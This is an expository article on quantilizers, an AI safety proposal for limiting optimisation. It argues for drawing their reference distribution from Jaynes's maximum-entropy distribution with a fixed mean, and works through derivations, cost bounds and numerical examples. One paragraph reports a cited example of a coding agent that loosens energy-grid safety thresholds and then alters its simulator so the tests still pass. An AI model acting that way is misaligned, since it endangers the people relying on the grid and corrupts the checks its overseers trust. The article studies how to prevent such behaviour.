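# The Maximum-Entropy Distribution with a Fixed Mean as a Reference for Quantilizers

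## How a quantilizer limits optimisation

A quantilizer is a decision rule for an AI system. It picks an action at random from the best few per cent of a fixed distribution over actions, whereas an ordinary optimiser takes the single best action it can find. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015 as a way to get useful work from a system whose designers have described their goal imperfectly. The rule is only as safe as the distribution it draws from. One candidate is the maximum-entropy distribution with a fixed mean, which comes from statistical physics and which the physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended when only the average is known.

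### The trouble with maximising

Taylor's example, which MIRI's *New paper* reproduces from her abstract, is a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Its action space is the set of trading plans its designers have listed or encoded. Profit is its proxy utility, the score that stands in for what the designers want. The damage from a crash is a hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy utility does not measure. Most profitable plans do little harm. But if the most profitable plan works by provoking a crash, a maximiser that searches widely enough will choose it, because the score does not count the damage.

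This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it is meant to measure once people optimise for it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this variety "extremal". The proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range of options, but strong selection picks options outside that range, where the relationship between the two is different. Weak optimisation may not reveal the problem, because it never reaches the options where the proxy fails.

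*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy does worse than an agent acting at random, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designers want. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent runs software for an energy grid and scores well when outages are few and simulation tests pass. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent taking random actions would be unlikely to get a code change accepted, let alone black out a region. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome (or one cluster of similar outcomes) carries no information about the value of another. This is harsher than most real settings, but the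 theorem still isolates competent search as the source of the danger.

Better proxies help, but Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers always introduce some error when they translate an intention into a formal objective, and that nobody can tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. They conclude that optimisation needs a principled limit. A quantilizer is one precise proposal for such a limit.

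### The rule

Each action *a* has a proxy utility u(a) and a hidden cost c(a), which is zero or more. The designers give the quantilizer a reference distribution, which assigns each action a probability p(a), and a fraction q between 0 and 1.

1. Rank the actions by proxy utility, best first.
2. Go down the ranking, adding up reference probabilities, until the total reaches q. If the last action would carry the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
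3. Divide each counted probability by q, so that together they make 1. Give every other action probability zero, and draw one action.

Suppose the trading system has just four plans and q is 0.05. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Profit | Reference probability | Quantilizer's probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provoke a crash and bet on it | 90 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Borrow heavily to bet on a merger | 40 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 7.5 |
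| Buy undervalued shares | 10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold an index fund | 5 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The top 5% includes all of the crash plan's probability but only 0.03 of the merger plan's 0.08, so the quantilizer chooses the merger plan with probability 0.03/0.05 = 0.60. Expected profit rises from 11 under the reference distribution to 60 under the quantilizer, compared with 90 for a maximiser. The last column gives the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an action is under the agent's policy than under the reference distribution. For a maximiser, the crash plan's density ratio would be 50.

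At q = 1 the quantilizer reproduces its reference distribution. As q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser, but whatever the value of q, it never takes an action that has zero probability under the reference distribution.

### The guarantee

Step 2 never counts more of an action than its whole reference probability, and step 3 divides by q. Writing π(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing *a*, it follows that for every action

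π(a) ≤ p(a)/q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was. To get from probabilities to harm, multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a).

The expected hidden cost of the quantilizer's choice is therefore at most 1/q times the mean hidden cost of the reference distribution. The proof doesn't require knowing which actions are costly, or how costly they are. In MIRI's examples, a system that draws from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of its reference distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

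If an action has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most 1 in 100, even if it has the highest proxy utility. If the action causes a market crash with a hidden cost of 1,000, it adds 0.1 to the mean cost under the reference distribution and at most 10 under the quantilizer. A maximiser that ranks the action first always chooses it, so its mean cost is 1,000.

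The bound can be tight. If the crash plan in the table has a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other plans have none, the mean cost is 20 under the reference distribution and 400 under the quantilizer, exactly 20 times as much. This is the worst case, because all the harm comes from the actions with the best scores. Demski and Garrabrant use the bound in reverse to find the smallest acceptable fraction, which is the reference distribution's average error divided by the acceptable expected error. They also point out that it is tempting to lower the fraction, because doing so appears to improve performance until the system fails, possibly all at once.

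The second inequality depends on hidden costs never being negative. If some actions are better than their scores suggest, harms and windfalls can cancel in the reference distribution's average, and selection may then keep the harms while dropping the windfalls. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what remains of the guarantee. Let the reference distribution's average hidden cost, net of hidden benefits, be at most k, and let no action have a hidden benefit above b. The quantilizer's expected net cost is then at most

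k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With q = 0.01 and b = 1, the extra term is 99. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden costs have a ceiling, a guarantee exists only at q = 1, where the quantilizer copies the reference distribution.

### Why no other rule does better

Any policy that keeps every density ratio at or below 1/q has the same cost bound, because the proof uses only this cap. Taylor showed that the quantilizer has the greatest expected proxy utility of all these policies. Under the cap, a policy can give each action a probability of at most p(a)/q. If it gives a better action less than this maximum while giving some probability to a worse one, moving probability from the worse action to the better one raises expected proxy utility without breaking the cap. Such moves are possible until the best actions have their maximum probability, and the resulting policy is the quantilizer.

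A policy that exceeds the cap on any action loses the guarantee. Suppose a policy makes one action 150 times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, and the entire hidden cost lies on that action. The policy's expected cost is then 150 times the reference mean. A policy's worst-case expected cost therefore depends only on its largest density ratio. Carey's forum essay *When to use quantilization* combines these results to show that varying q traces out the best available trade-off between proxy utility and guaranteed cost.

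A quantilizer is optimal only under a particular state of ignorance about the cost function. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the assumption as adversarial, meaning that the cost function is the worst one for which the average action still has a low cost. Designers who know more can do better. For example, Carey shows that when hidden harms have a known ceiling and hidden benefits have none, the best guarantee comes from either maximising or imitating the reference distribution, never from anything in between.

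### Sampling, and how to measure the pressure

A real action space is far too large to rank. Comments on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, cover how to build a quantilizer today. The builder draws N proposals from a model trusted to propose safe actions, scores them, and picks one at random from the top-scoring share. A cruder method is to keep the best of the N.

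Both methods respect a cap on the density ratio exactly, even with few draws. Best-of-N can select an action only if it appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times p(a). Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Choosing at random from the top k of N draws gives each draw at most a 1-in-k chance, so no action becomes more than N/k times as likely as under p. When k = qN, this cap is also 1/q. These caps are relative to the distribution the draws actually come from. Carey notes that a system trained on samples from a reference distribution only approximates it, and the theorem does not cover that error.

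Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers distribute probability differently. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the simple case in which the reference distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and the score is the number drawn. The best of n draws has density n·x^(n−1), which reaches n only at x = 1. For n = 100, the density ratio is about 37 at the 99th percentile, and about 37% of the selected draws fall outside the top 1%. The average score is 0.990, compared with 0.995 for a quantilizer whose density ratio is also capped at 100. Taylor's theorem implies that the quantilizer's average must be at least as high.

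The KL divergence from the reference distribution measures how hard a system optimises. It is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken under the agent's policy. When a quantilizer's top fraction q contains only whole actions, every chosen action has a density ratio of 1/q, so the KL divergence, or optimisation pressure, is ln(1/q). It is 0 at q = 1 and about 4.6 at q = 0.01, and each halving of q adds about 0.7. For best-of-n, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for 100 draws. Best-of-100 and the 0.01-quantilizer have the same worst case, but best-of-100 stays closer to the reference distribution on average.

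Marklund and colleagues use "optimisation pressure" in a slightly different sense, to mean the weight an agent gives to proxy reward against a penalty on its KL divergence from a reference distribution. For agents with this penalty, they prove a hopeful counterpart to their catastrophe theorem. However little information designers can convey, there is some proxy and some positive pressure with which the agent does better than the best uninformed policy, provided that the policies that look equally good in advance differ in their real value. The theorem does not give the right pressure for a proxy that designers already have.

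### Why the choice has to be random

In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a LessWrong reader asks why an agent shouldn't simply take the action at the 99th percentile if the top 1% of actions is acceptable. The problem is that always taking one fixed action makes it 1/p(a) times as likely as it is under the reference distribution. For an action with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, the factor is 10,000, which is a hundred times the 0.01-quantilizer's cap of 100. In a continuous action space the factor is infinite. If that one action is the one with the hidden harm, the agent is certain to cause it. Demski and Garrabrant compare the situation to a large heap of apples with a rotten one somewhere in it. An apple picked at random is very likely sound, even though nobody has inspected any particular apple.

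The same objection applies to some rules that look cautious, such as adding a bonus to each action's score for being common under the reference distribution and then maximising the sum. *When to use quantilization* explains that an agent following this rule still tends to settle on one fixed action, and that its worst case is as bad as a maximiser's.

The reader also suggests discarding the extreme top and sampling between, say, the 90th and 99th percentiles. This concentrates all the probability in 9% of the reference distribution, so the density ratio rises from 10 to about 11 while the expected proxy utility falls. Under a worst-case cost, both changes are for the worse. The change helps only if the designers have reason to think that disasters are concentrated in the last 1%, which one respondent accepts for a modest task such as stacking blocks. Another respondent argues that a designer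 who knew the statistical distribution of the proxy's errors could calculate the best percentile and take that action every time, though small mistakes in the assumed distributions can change the answer considerably. The same respondent is not fully satisfied with the worst-case assumption either, and it is certainly pessimistic, since no adversary places the hidden costs in reality. However, it requires designers to know only one average, taken under the reference distribution.

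### What the theorem takes as given

That average depends on the reference distribution, and the proof holds for any choice of it, even a terrible one. The reference distribution in the table assigned a market crash a probability of 1 in 50, and the quantilizer chose the crash 40% of the time without violating its guarantee.

A reference distribution is usable only if its mean hidden cost is low enough that 1/q times as much is still tolerable, and its top fraction q contains actions that accomplish the task. Taylor and colleagues call the conflict between these requirements the main problem with quantilizers. A distribution confined to harmless actions may contain none that cures a disease or beats the market, while one broad enough to include such actions will probably include dangerous ones too. Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them, but this approach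 depends on how well that distribution can be learned. The bound also applies only to a single choice, and over a series of separate choices the factors of 1/q can multiply.

Demski and Garrabrant ask where "trusted" distributions come from and how anyone would estimate the average error under one. Taylor's theorem assumes a reference distribution for which both questions have been answered. It doesn't show where a safe one comes from, or whether designers who know little more than an average could construct it.

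## Why maximising entropy under a fixed mean gives an exponential form

Many distributions can have the same mean. A distribution whose mean cost is 1 might pick only actions that cost about 1, or it might pick actions that cost 0 999 times in 1,000 and an action that costs 1,000 the rest of the time. Jaynes's rule is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, which *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (Jaynes, 1957) describes as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". The resulting distribution always has an exponential form, meaning that each extra unit of the averaged quantity multiplies an action's probability by a constant factor.

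### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a list of outcomes with probabilities p(a), it is

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where outcomes of probability zero add nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain. For n outcomes it is greatest when all are equally likely, and its value is then ln n. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.33.

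This formula treats every item on the list alike. Sometimes the items deserve different weights, for instance because one entry stands for a thousand nearly identical trading plans. The general formula therefore includes a counting measure m(a), which is the weight an action has before anyone applies a constraint:

H = −Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/m(a)).

If every weight is 1, this reduces to Shannon's formula. For a continuous quantity, the sum becomes an integral, and Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, showed that m corresponds to how densely the underlying points lie. The resulting distribution depends on m, which maximising entropy does not determine. The derivation below works for any choice of m.

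### The derivation

Let c(a) be the quantity whose mean the designers want to fix, and let μ be the value they want for that mean. For a quantilizer, the natural choice is cost, because the guarantee depends on the reference distribution's mean cost. The guarantee doesn't require knowing the cost of each action, but building a maximum-entropy reference does. In this section, c(a) is therefore a cost the designers can measure, which may miss part of the harm.

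The task is to maximise H subject to two conditions:

Σ p(a) = 1 and Σ p(a)c(a) = μ.

The standard method is to subtract from H a multiple of the amount by which each condition fails. The multiples, ν and λ, are called Lagrange multipliers:

L = −Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/m(a)) − ν(Σ p(a) − 1) − λ(Σ p(a)c(a) − μ).

At the maximum, a tiny change in any one probability leaves L unchanged, so the derivative of L with respect to each p(a) is zero:

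−ln(p(a)/m(a)) − 1 − ν − λc(a) = 0.

The logarithm of p(a)/m(a) is therefore a straight-line function of c(a). Taking exponentials gives

p(a) = m(a)e^(−λc(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ m(a)e^(−λc(a)).

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call it the partition function, and they call p the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution. In their version c is energy, and λ is larger when the temperature is lower.

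Three equally weighted actions, with costs of 1, 2 and 3, illustrate why the form is exponential. Moving a small amount of probability from the middle action to the other two, half to each, leaves the mean unchanged. If entropy is already at its maximum, neither this shift nor its reverse can raise it. This requires ln p(2) to be halfway between ln p(1) and ln p(3), so the probability changes by the same factor from cost 1 to cost 2 as from cost 2 to cost 3.

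The mean determines λ. Under the Gibbs distribution the mean of c equals −d(ln Z)/dλ, which falls steadily as λ rises, so at most one value of λ gives the required μ. If μ equals the average under m, λ is zero and the constraint has no effect. A lower μ makes λ positive, so the distribution favours low-cost actions, while a higher μ makes λ negative, so it favours high-cost ones. A designer who sets a generous cost budget and requires the mean to equal it could therefore get a reference that favours high-cost actions. *Maximizing Entropy with an Expectation Constraint and One-Parameter Exponential Families of Distributions* (Neuhoff, 2024) also treats the case in which the mean has only an upper limit. This suits a safety budget better because λ never needs to be negative.

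A zero derivative could mark something other than a maximum. The KL divergence settles the matter. In symbols, for two distributions r and p, it is

KL(r‖p) = Σ r(a) ln(r(a)/p(a)),

which is never negative and is zero only if r and p are the same. Let p be the Gibbs distribution and r any other distribution that meets both conditions. Since ln(p(a)/m(a)) equals −λc(a) − ln Z, its average depends only on the mean of c, which is μ under both distributions. Substituting this into the two entropies gives

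H(p) − H(r) = KL(r‖p).

Every other distribution with the same mean therefore has less entropy than the Gibbs distribution, and the difference equals that distribution's KL divergence from the Gibbs distribution.

The method also works when several averages are fixed, with one multiplier for each. Jaynes notes that an average that adds no information has a multiplier of zero, and that the equations have no solution if the averages contradict each other.

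### Jaynes's die

Jaynes illustrated the rule with a die in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, and Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* restates the problem. Someone has tossed a die many times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss.

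Here c is the number of spots on a face, and every face has weight 1. Solving for λ with the mean fixed gives λ = −0.371, so each face is e^0.371, or about 1.45, times as likely as the face with one fewer spot.

| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Maximum entropy, mean 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

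The entropy is 1.61 nats, compared with 1.79 for the fair die. Other dice have the same average. One that shows only 4s and 5s, equally often, has an entropy of 0.69, and one that shows a 1 on 30% of tosses and a 6 on the rest has 0.61. Choosing either die would rule out four faces, though the report gives no reason to rule out any.

### When a solution exists

If the list of actions is finite, then for any mean strictly between the smallest and largest values of c, there is a λ that gives that mean. If the range is infinite, such a λ may not exist. The table shows some standard cases, all with uniform weights.

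| Possible values | What the designers fix | Maximum-entropy distribution | Chance of exceeding x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, … | Mean μ | Geometric: (1/(1+μ))·(μ/(1+μ))^x | (μ/(1+μ))^(x+1) |
| All x ≥ 0 | Mean μ | Exponential: (1/μ)e^(−x/μ) | e^(−x/μ) |
| All real numbers | Mean only | None | |
| All real numbers | Mean and variance | Normal | Falls faster than any exponential |
| All x ≥ 1 | Mean of ln x, equal to 1/α | Power law: αx^(−α−1) | x^(−α) |

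With a mean of 1, the geometric distribution gives 0 a probability of 1/2, and the probability halves with each successive integer. The exponential distribution with the same mean has a 37% chance of exceeding 1 and a 0.0045% chance of exceeding 10.

On the whole real line, Z is infinite for every λ, because e^(−λx) is constant when λ is zero and otherwise grows without limit in one direction. Entropy has no maximum here, since widening a normal distribution centred on the required mean raises its entropy without limit. This problem does not arise for a cost that cannot fall below zero. But if hidden benefits can offset harm, and neither has an upper limit, then net cost ranges over the whole line and fixing its mean is not enough to determine a reference.

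The exponential form can also fail when the list of actions is infinite. If c is bounded and all the actions have equal weight, Z is infinite for every λ. The form can fail even if c grows without limit. Neuhoff found neither a proof that it always works in this case nor a counterexample in the literature for a single mean, so he constructed a counterexample. In it, some distributions have arbitrarily large means, but the means of the Gibbs distributions never exceed a fixed bound.

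For example, suppose the actions that cost k have a total weight of e^k/k³, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Z is then finite only if λ is at least 1, and at λ = 1 the mean cost is about 1.37, the highest mean any Gibbs distribution can have here. Designers who ask for a mean of 2 can mix the λ = 1 distribution with a small chance of a high-cost action. As they make that chance smaller and the cost higher, keeping the mean at 2, the entropy approaches an upper limit that no distribution with that mean reaches.

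Plans and programs can behave like this if cost rises with length, because the number of possible plans and programs grows exponentially with length. A real system has some maximum output length, so its action space is finite and a solution exists. But in such a case the solution gives a small probability to the highest-cost actions the system can encode, and it changes whenever the designers change the maximum length.

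### The tail depends on the quantity averaged

The last row of the table has a power law, which is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If the designers fix the mean of ln x, the same derivation gives e^(−λ ln x), which is x^(−λ). *Zipf's law, power laws, and maximum entropy* (2012) applies this to the positive integers, where fixing the mean logarithm (equivalently, the geometric mean) yields a pure power law with any exponent above 1. Zipf's law, in which the exponent is exactly 1, is excluded because its probabilities would not add up to a finite number. *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes* (2019) describes the same mechanism in physical terms. Probability is exponential in energy, so if energy is the logarithm of size, probability follows a power law in size. Fixing both the ordinary mean and the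 geometric mean gives a power law whose far tail is exponential.

The choice of which average to fix greatly affects the probability of large losses. If losses are at least 1 and designers fix the mean loss at 2, the maximum-entropy distribution gives a loss above 20 a probability of about 1 in 180 million. If they instead fix the mean logarithm of the loss at one half, they get a power law with α = 2. Its mean is also 2, but it gives a loss above 20 a probability of 1 in 400.

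Any distribution is the maximum-entropy distribution for some constraint. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), an online notebook critical of the method, points out that one can obtain any probability density by constraining the mean of its own logarithm. Entropy alone therefore gives no reason to expect an exponential tail. The distribution of cost has one because someone chose to fix the mean of cost, measured in particular units.

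### Sampling from the distribution, or modelling with it

Suppose designers build a sampler that draws actions from a maximum-entropy reference, and the resulting costs are exponential with a mean of 1. About 1 draw in 22,000 then has a cost above 10. This frequency follows from how the sampler works, and the designers could check it by drawing a few million actions and counting those with costs above 10.

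Now suppose that the actions come from human traders, and the designers know only that the traders' mean cost is 1. The designers can use the same exponential distribution, but this time it is a guess about the traders. The traders' cost might be 0 on 999 days in 1,000 and 1,000 on the other day, which still gives a mean of 1. The exponential distribution gives a cost of at least 1,000 a probability of e^(−1000), which has 434 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

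The difference matters because a quantilizer's guarantee applies to the distribution it draws from. A designer can give a sampler an exponential tail, but describing the traders with an exponential formula does not give their distribution that tail.

Jaynes held that the maximum-entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely to appear, provided that the calculation includes every constraint operating in the experiment. In his illustration, Mr. A knows the means of two quantities, Mr. B also knows the mean of a third, and each works out a maximum-entropy distribution. Unless the third mean equals the value Mr. A's distribution predicts, the observed frequencies cannot fully agree with that distribution. They may not agree with Mr. B's either, since the experiment may be subject to constraints that neither man knows.

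Jaynes saw a historical example of a missing constraint in the physics of 1900. Gibbs's method gave wrong values for heat capacities because it didn't include the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels. Jaynes concluded that the maximum-entropy principle is most useful when its predictions fail, because the failure reveals something unknown. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where a wrong heat capacity harms nobody, but with an AI system the failure that reveals the missing constraint might be a market crash.

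In physics, there is also a separate reason to expect an exponential distribution, which *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* traces to Boltzmann. When a small system exchanges energy with much larger surroundings, the probability of each of its states is proportional to the number of arrangements left open to the surroundings. Each unit of energy the system takes cuts this number by nearly the same factor, so the probability falls exponentially with energy. This argument does not carry over to traders' losses, because no comparable mechanism regulates them.

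A theorem about large samples leads to a similar condition. If we draw many large samples from a uniform distribution and keep only those with the required average, the remaining samples will almost certainly look like the maximum-entropy distribution. The method is a good shortcut here because the uniform distribution did generate the data. The notebook accepts the method in this case but rejects it as a general rule of inference. It also objects that a statistician who has every individual observation has no reason to keep only the mean. By the same reasoning, designers with full records of human trades could use the whole distribution of costs.

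Even when a model includes the right constraint, knowing one average may help little in predicting other quantities. Jaynes considered an impurity atom that can occupy various places in a crystal, where past measurements give an average of 0.3 for the cosine of an angle related to its position. The maximum-entropy estimate of the squared sine is 0.48, close to the 0.50 he would have assigned without the measurements, and the uncertainty is 0.35 either way. Predictions in statistical mechanics are far sharper because they concern totals over an enormous number of microscopic states, whereas a single choice of trading plan is more like the position of one impurity atom.

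Even in a sampler, only the measured quantity c is guaranteed to have an exponential tail. Suppose c is exponential with mean 1 and is the logarithm of the real damage. The damage then exceeds x with probability 1/x for x ≥ 1, so its mean is infinite even though the sampler is working as designed.

### The Gibbs form as an optimiser

The same exponential formula can also serve as a rule for choosing actions. Start with a reference distribution p and reweight each action by the exponential of a multiple of its proxy utility:

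π(a) = p(a)e^(βu(a)) / Σ p(b)e^(βu(b)).

This is an exponential tilt of the reference, and β sets its strength. At β = 0 the policy equals the reference, and on a finite action space a very large β turns it into a maximiser. The earlier derivation, with p in place of m and mean utility in place of mean cost, shows that the tilt has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of all policies with the same expected utility. In a single choice, an agent that maximises expected utility minus a KL penalty, like those Marklund and colleagues study, adopts this policy.

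"Gibbs distribution" can mean two things in a discussion of quantilizers. One is a maximum-entropy reference, which favours low-cost actions before any optimisation happens. The other is an exponential tilt, which shifts probability towards high-utility actions and is itself the optimiser. Maximising entropy with the mean of the proxy utility fixed at a high value produces an optimiser, even if the result is called a reference.

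In the die example, if spots count as utility and the fair die is the reference, Jaynes's distribution is a tilt with β = 0.371. A quantilizer that takes the top two thirds of the faces, choosing 3, 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability, also averages 4.5. The tilt stays closer to the fair die on average, with a KL divergence of 0.18 nats compared with 0.41 for the quantilizer, but the quantilizer has the better worst case because its largest density ratio is 1.5, compared with 2.1 for the tilt.

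On an unbounded scale, the worst-case gap has no limit. Let the reference be exponential with mean 1, and let the score be the number drawn. The top 10% of the distribution starts at ln 10, or 2.30. For draws above any threshold, the excess over that threshold is also exponential with mean 1, so the 0.1-quantilizer has a mean of 2.30 + 1 = 3.30. Its KL divergence from the reference is also ln 10.

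Tilting this reference multiplies e^(−x) by e^(βx), which gives another exponential distribution, with mean 1/(1 − β). For a mean of 3.30, β must be about 0.697. An exponential distribution with mean M has a KL divergence of M − 1 − ln M from the one with mean 1, which is 1.11 nats for M = 3.30.

| | Reference | 0.1-quantilizer | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
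| KL divergence from reference (nats) | 0 | 2.30 | 1.11 |
| Largest density ratio | 1 | 10 | No limit |
| Chance of a score above 10 | 0.0045% | 0.045% | 4.8% |

The tilt's density ratio is about 0.303e^(0.697x). It passes 10 near x = 5, and is about 320 at x = 10 and 340,000 at x = 20. Suppose all the hidden harm lies in scores above 20, and is severe enough that the reference distribution's mean harm is 1. The quantilizer's mean harm is then 10, and the tilt's is about 1.1 million. A small KL divergence does not prevent this, because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so even an enormous ratio on very rare actions adds little to it.

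The tilt does badly in this comparison because the score is unbounded above. If proxy utility lies between a known minimum and maximum, the density ratio is at most e^(β(max − min)), and the tilt has the same kind of cost guarantee as the quantilizer. By Taylor's optimality result, the tilt's largest density ratio is still at least as large as the quantilizer's at the same expected utility.

The two methods also treat a maximum-entropy reference differently. Tilting m(a)e^(−λc(a)) towards utility gives probabilities proportional to m(a)e^(βu(a) − λc(a)). The mean constraint then acts only as a penalty, in which β units of cost cancel λ units of utility, so a high enough utility can outweigh any measured cost. A quantilizer, by contrast, never gives an action a probability above m(a)e^(−λc(a))/(qZ), however high its utility.

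## The case for a maximum-entropy reference

Nobody appears to have proposed a quantilizer that draws from Jaynes's maximum-entropy distribution with the mean cost fixed, so the case for it has to draw on related work. Jaynes and others defended maximum entropy as the right way to choose a distribution given an average. AI researchers have studied quantilizers with a uniform reference, which is the maximum-entropy distribution when there is no mean constraint.

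### The procedure

For a finite list of actions, the designers would proceed as follows.

1. List the actions, giving each the same weight unless there is a reason not to.
2. State a cost of zero or more for each action, covering whatever harm they can measure.
3. Fix the mean cost μ that the reference should have.
4. Solve for λ by trial and error, leaving it at zero if the uniform distribution already costs less than μ.
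5. Sample from the resulting distribution. One way is to draw an action uniformly from the list, keep it with probability e^(−λc(a)), and otherwise draw again.
6. Rank the samples by proxy utility.
7. Keep the top fraction q and choose one at random.

Suppose there are 100 actions, of which 90 have cost 0 and 10 have cost 1. A uniform choice has a mean cost of 0.1, and the designers want a mean cost of 0.02. The ten cost-1 actions must then share a probability of 0.02, which is 0.002 each, while each cost-0 action gets 0.98/90, or about 0.0109. The ratio of the larger probability to the smaller is 5.44, so λ is ln 5.44, or 1.69.

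With q = 0.1, the expected cost of the quantilizer's choice is at most 0.02/0.1 = 0.2. The expected cost reaches this bound if the costly actions have the highest proxy utility. The top 10% of probability then consists of 0.02 from costly actions and 0.08 from free ones, so the agent picks a costly action one time in five. With a uniform reference, the same quantilizer would pick a costly action every time.

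Every distribution with a mean of 0.02 has the same cap, so the reason to prefer the one with the most entropy is usefulness, not the guarantee. A reference could also reach that mean by putting 0.98 on one free action, such as doing nothing, and 0.02 on one costly action. A quantilizer with that reference could never take any of the other 98 listed actions, one of which might be the only one that completes the task. The maximum-entropy reference gives every listed action some probability. If the one useful action is free and ranks first, the quantilizer takes it about 11% of the time. This benefit shrinks as the list grows, because it depends on the share of listed actions that are useful. If only one in a million is useful, the chance is about 1 in 100,000.

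### Assuming nothing further

Shore and Johnson (1978), in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, quote Jaynes's claim that choosing any distribution other than the maximum-entropy one would be an "arbitrary assumption of information which by hypothesis we do not have". Under a maximum-entropy reference, two actions with the same cost and the same weight have the same probability. A designer who makes one of them more likely is expressing a preference between them and, on Jaynes's view, should be able to give a reason for it. A good reason belongs in the calculation as another constraint.

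Jaynes also required that two people with the same information assign the same probabilities. He disagreed with statisticians such as Leonard Savage, who allowed people with identical information to hold different opinions. He accepted an engineer's judgement about a machine if it rested on facts such as stress calculations and rates of wear. Under this requirement, two teams with the same action list, costs and budget would build the same reference for a quantilizer, and an outside inspector could rebuild it.

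The information has to be what Jaynes called testable, meaning that a procedure can determine whether a proposed distribution agrees with it. "The mean cost is 0.02" is testable. His example of an untestable statement is that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100. Much of what designers know about dangerous actions is probably untestable in the same way, and they would have to turn it into numbers before the method could use it.

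Jaynes also gave a counting argument. Suppose 100 tosses of his die average 4.5. They could be fifty 4s and fifty 5s, which can occur in about 10^29 different orders. They could also be five 1s, eight 2s, twelve 3s, seventeen 4s, twenty-three 5s and thirty-five 6s, which is close to the maximum-entropy distribution and can occur in about 4 × 10^65 orders. Jaynes showed that for M tosses the ratio between two such counts grows roughly as e^(M(H − H′)), where H and H′ are the entropies of the two sets of frequencies. Anyone who considers all sequences equally plausible beforehand therefore has a strong reason to expect frequencies near the maximum-entropy distribution.

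### Shore and Johnson's axioms

Shore and Johnson thought the usual defence of maximum entropy was incomplete because it shows that entropy is a good measure of uncertainty, but not why anyone should maximise it instead of some other function. They quote Beneš, who used the method and called it "a reasonable and systematic way of throwing up our hands".

Their own argument begins with the method of inference. If there are several ways to solve a problem, the answers should agree. They turn this into four axioms:

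- The method gives a single answer.
- The answer does not depend on the coordinate system.
- Independent information about two independent systems leads to the same answer whether one treats the systems separately or together.
- Information about one group of states leads to the same answer whether one applies it within that group or to the whole distribution.

They derive from these that, when the information consists of averages, maximising any function other than entropy leads to a contradiction, unless that function always picks the same distribution as entropy does.

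Much of the case for maximum entropy depends on the axiom about independent systems. Suppose an agent picks a plan for each of two unconnected trading accounts. Each account has one risky plan and one safe plan, and the designers want the risky one chosen 20% of the time. Treating the accounts separately makes both choices risky 4% of the time, and so does maximising entropy over the four possible pairs. Minimising the sum of the squared probabilities also looks sensible, since it too gives the uniform distribution when there are no constraints. But applied to the four pairs, it gives probabilities of 0.6 for two safe plans, 0.2 for each mixed pair and 0 for two risky plans, which makes the choices in the two accounts depend on each other even though the designers didn't ask for that.

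The axiom about groups of states rules out similar interference. For example, a limit on the average cost of derivative trades should not change how likely one share purchase is relative to another.

Later work weakened the result. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation"*, found an error that affects finite lists, the case that matters most for a quantilizer. For such lists, the four axioms do not imply the general principle of choosing the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from a prior estimate (here, the designers' weights). The principle does follow with a fifth axiom, that the prior estimate should not change if new information already agrees with it. This axiom is easy to accept and matches step 4 of the procedure. Korbel and Jizba (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, make a more serious objection. They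 show that a one-parameter family of entropies is compatible with Shore and Johnson's axioms, so the axioms alone do not single out Shannon entropy.

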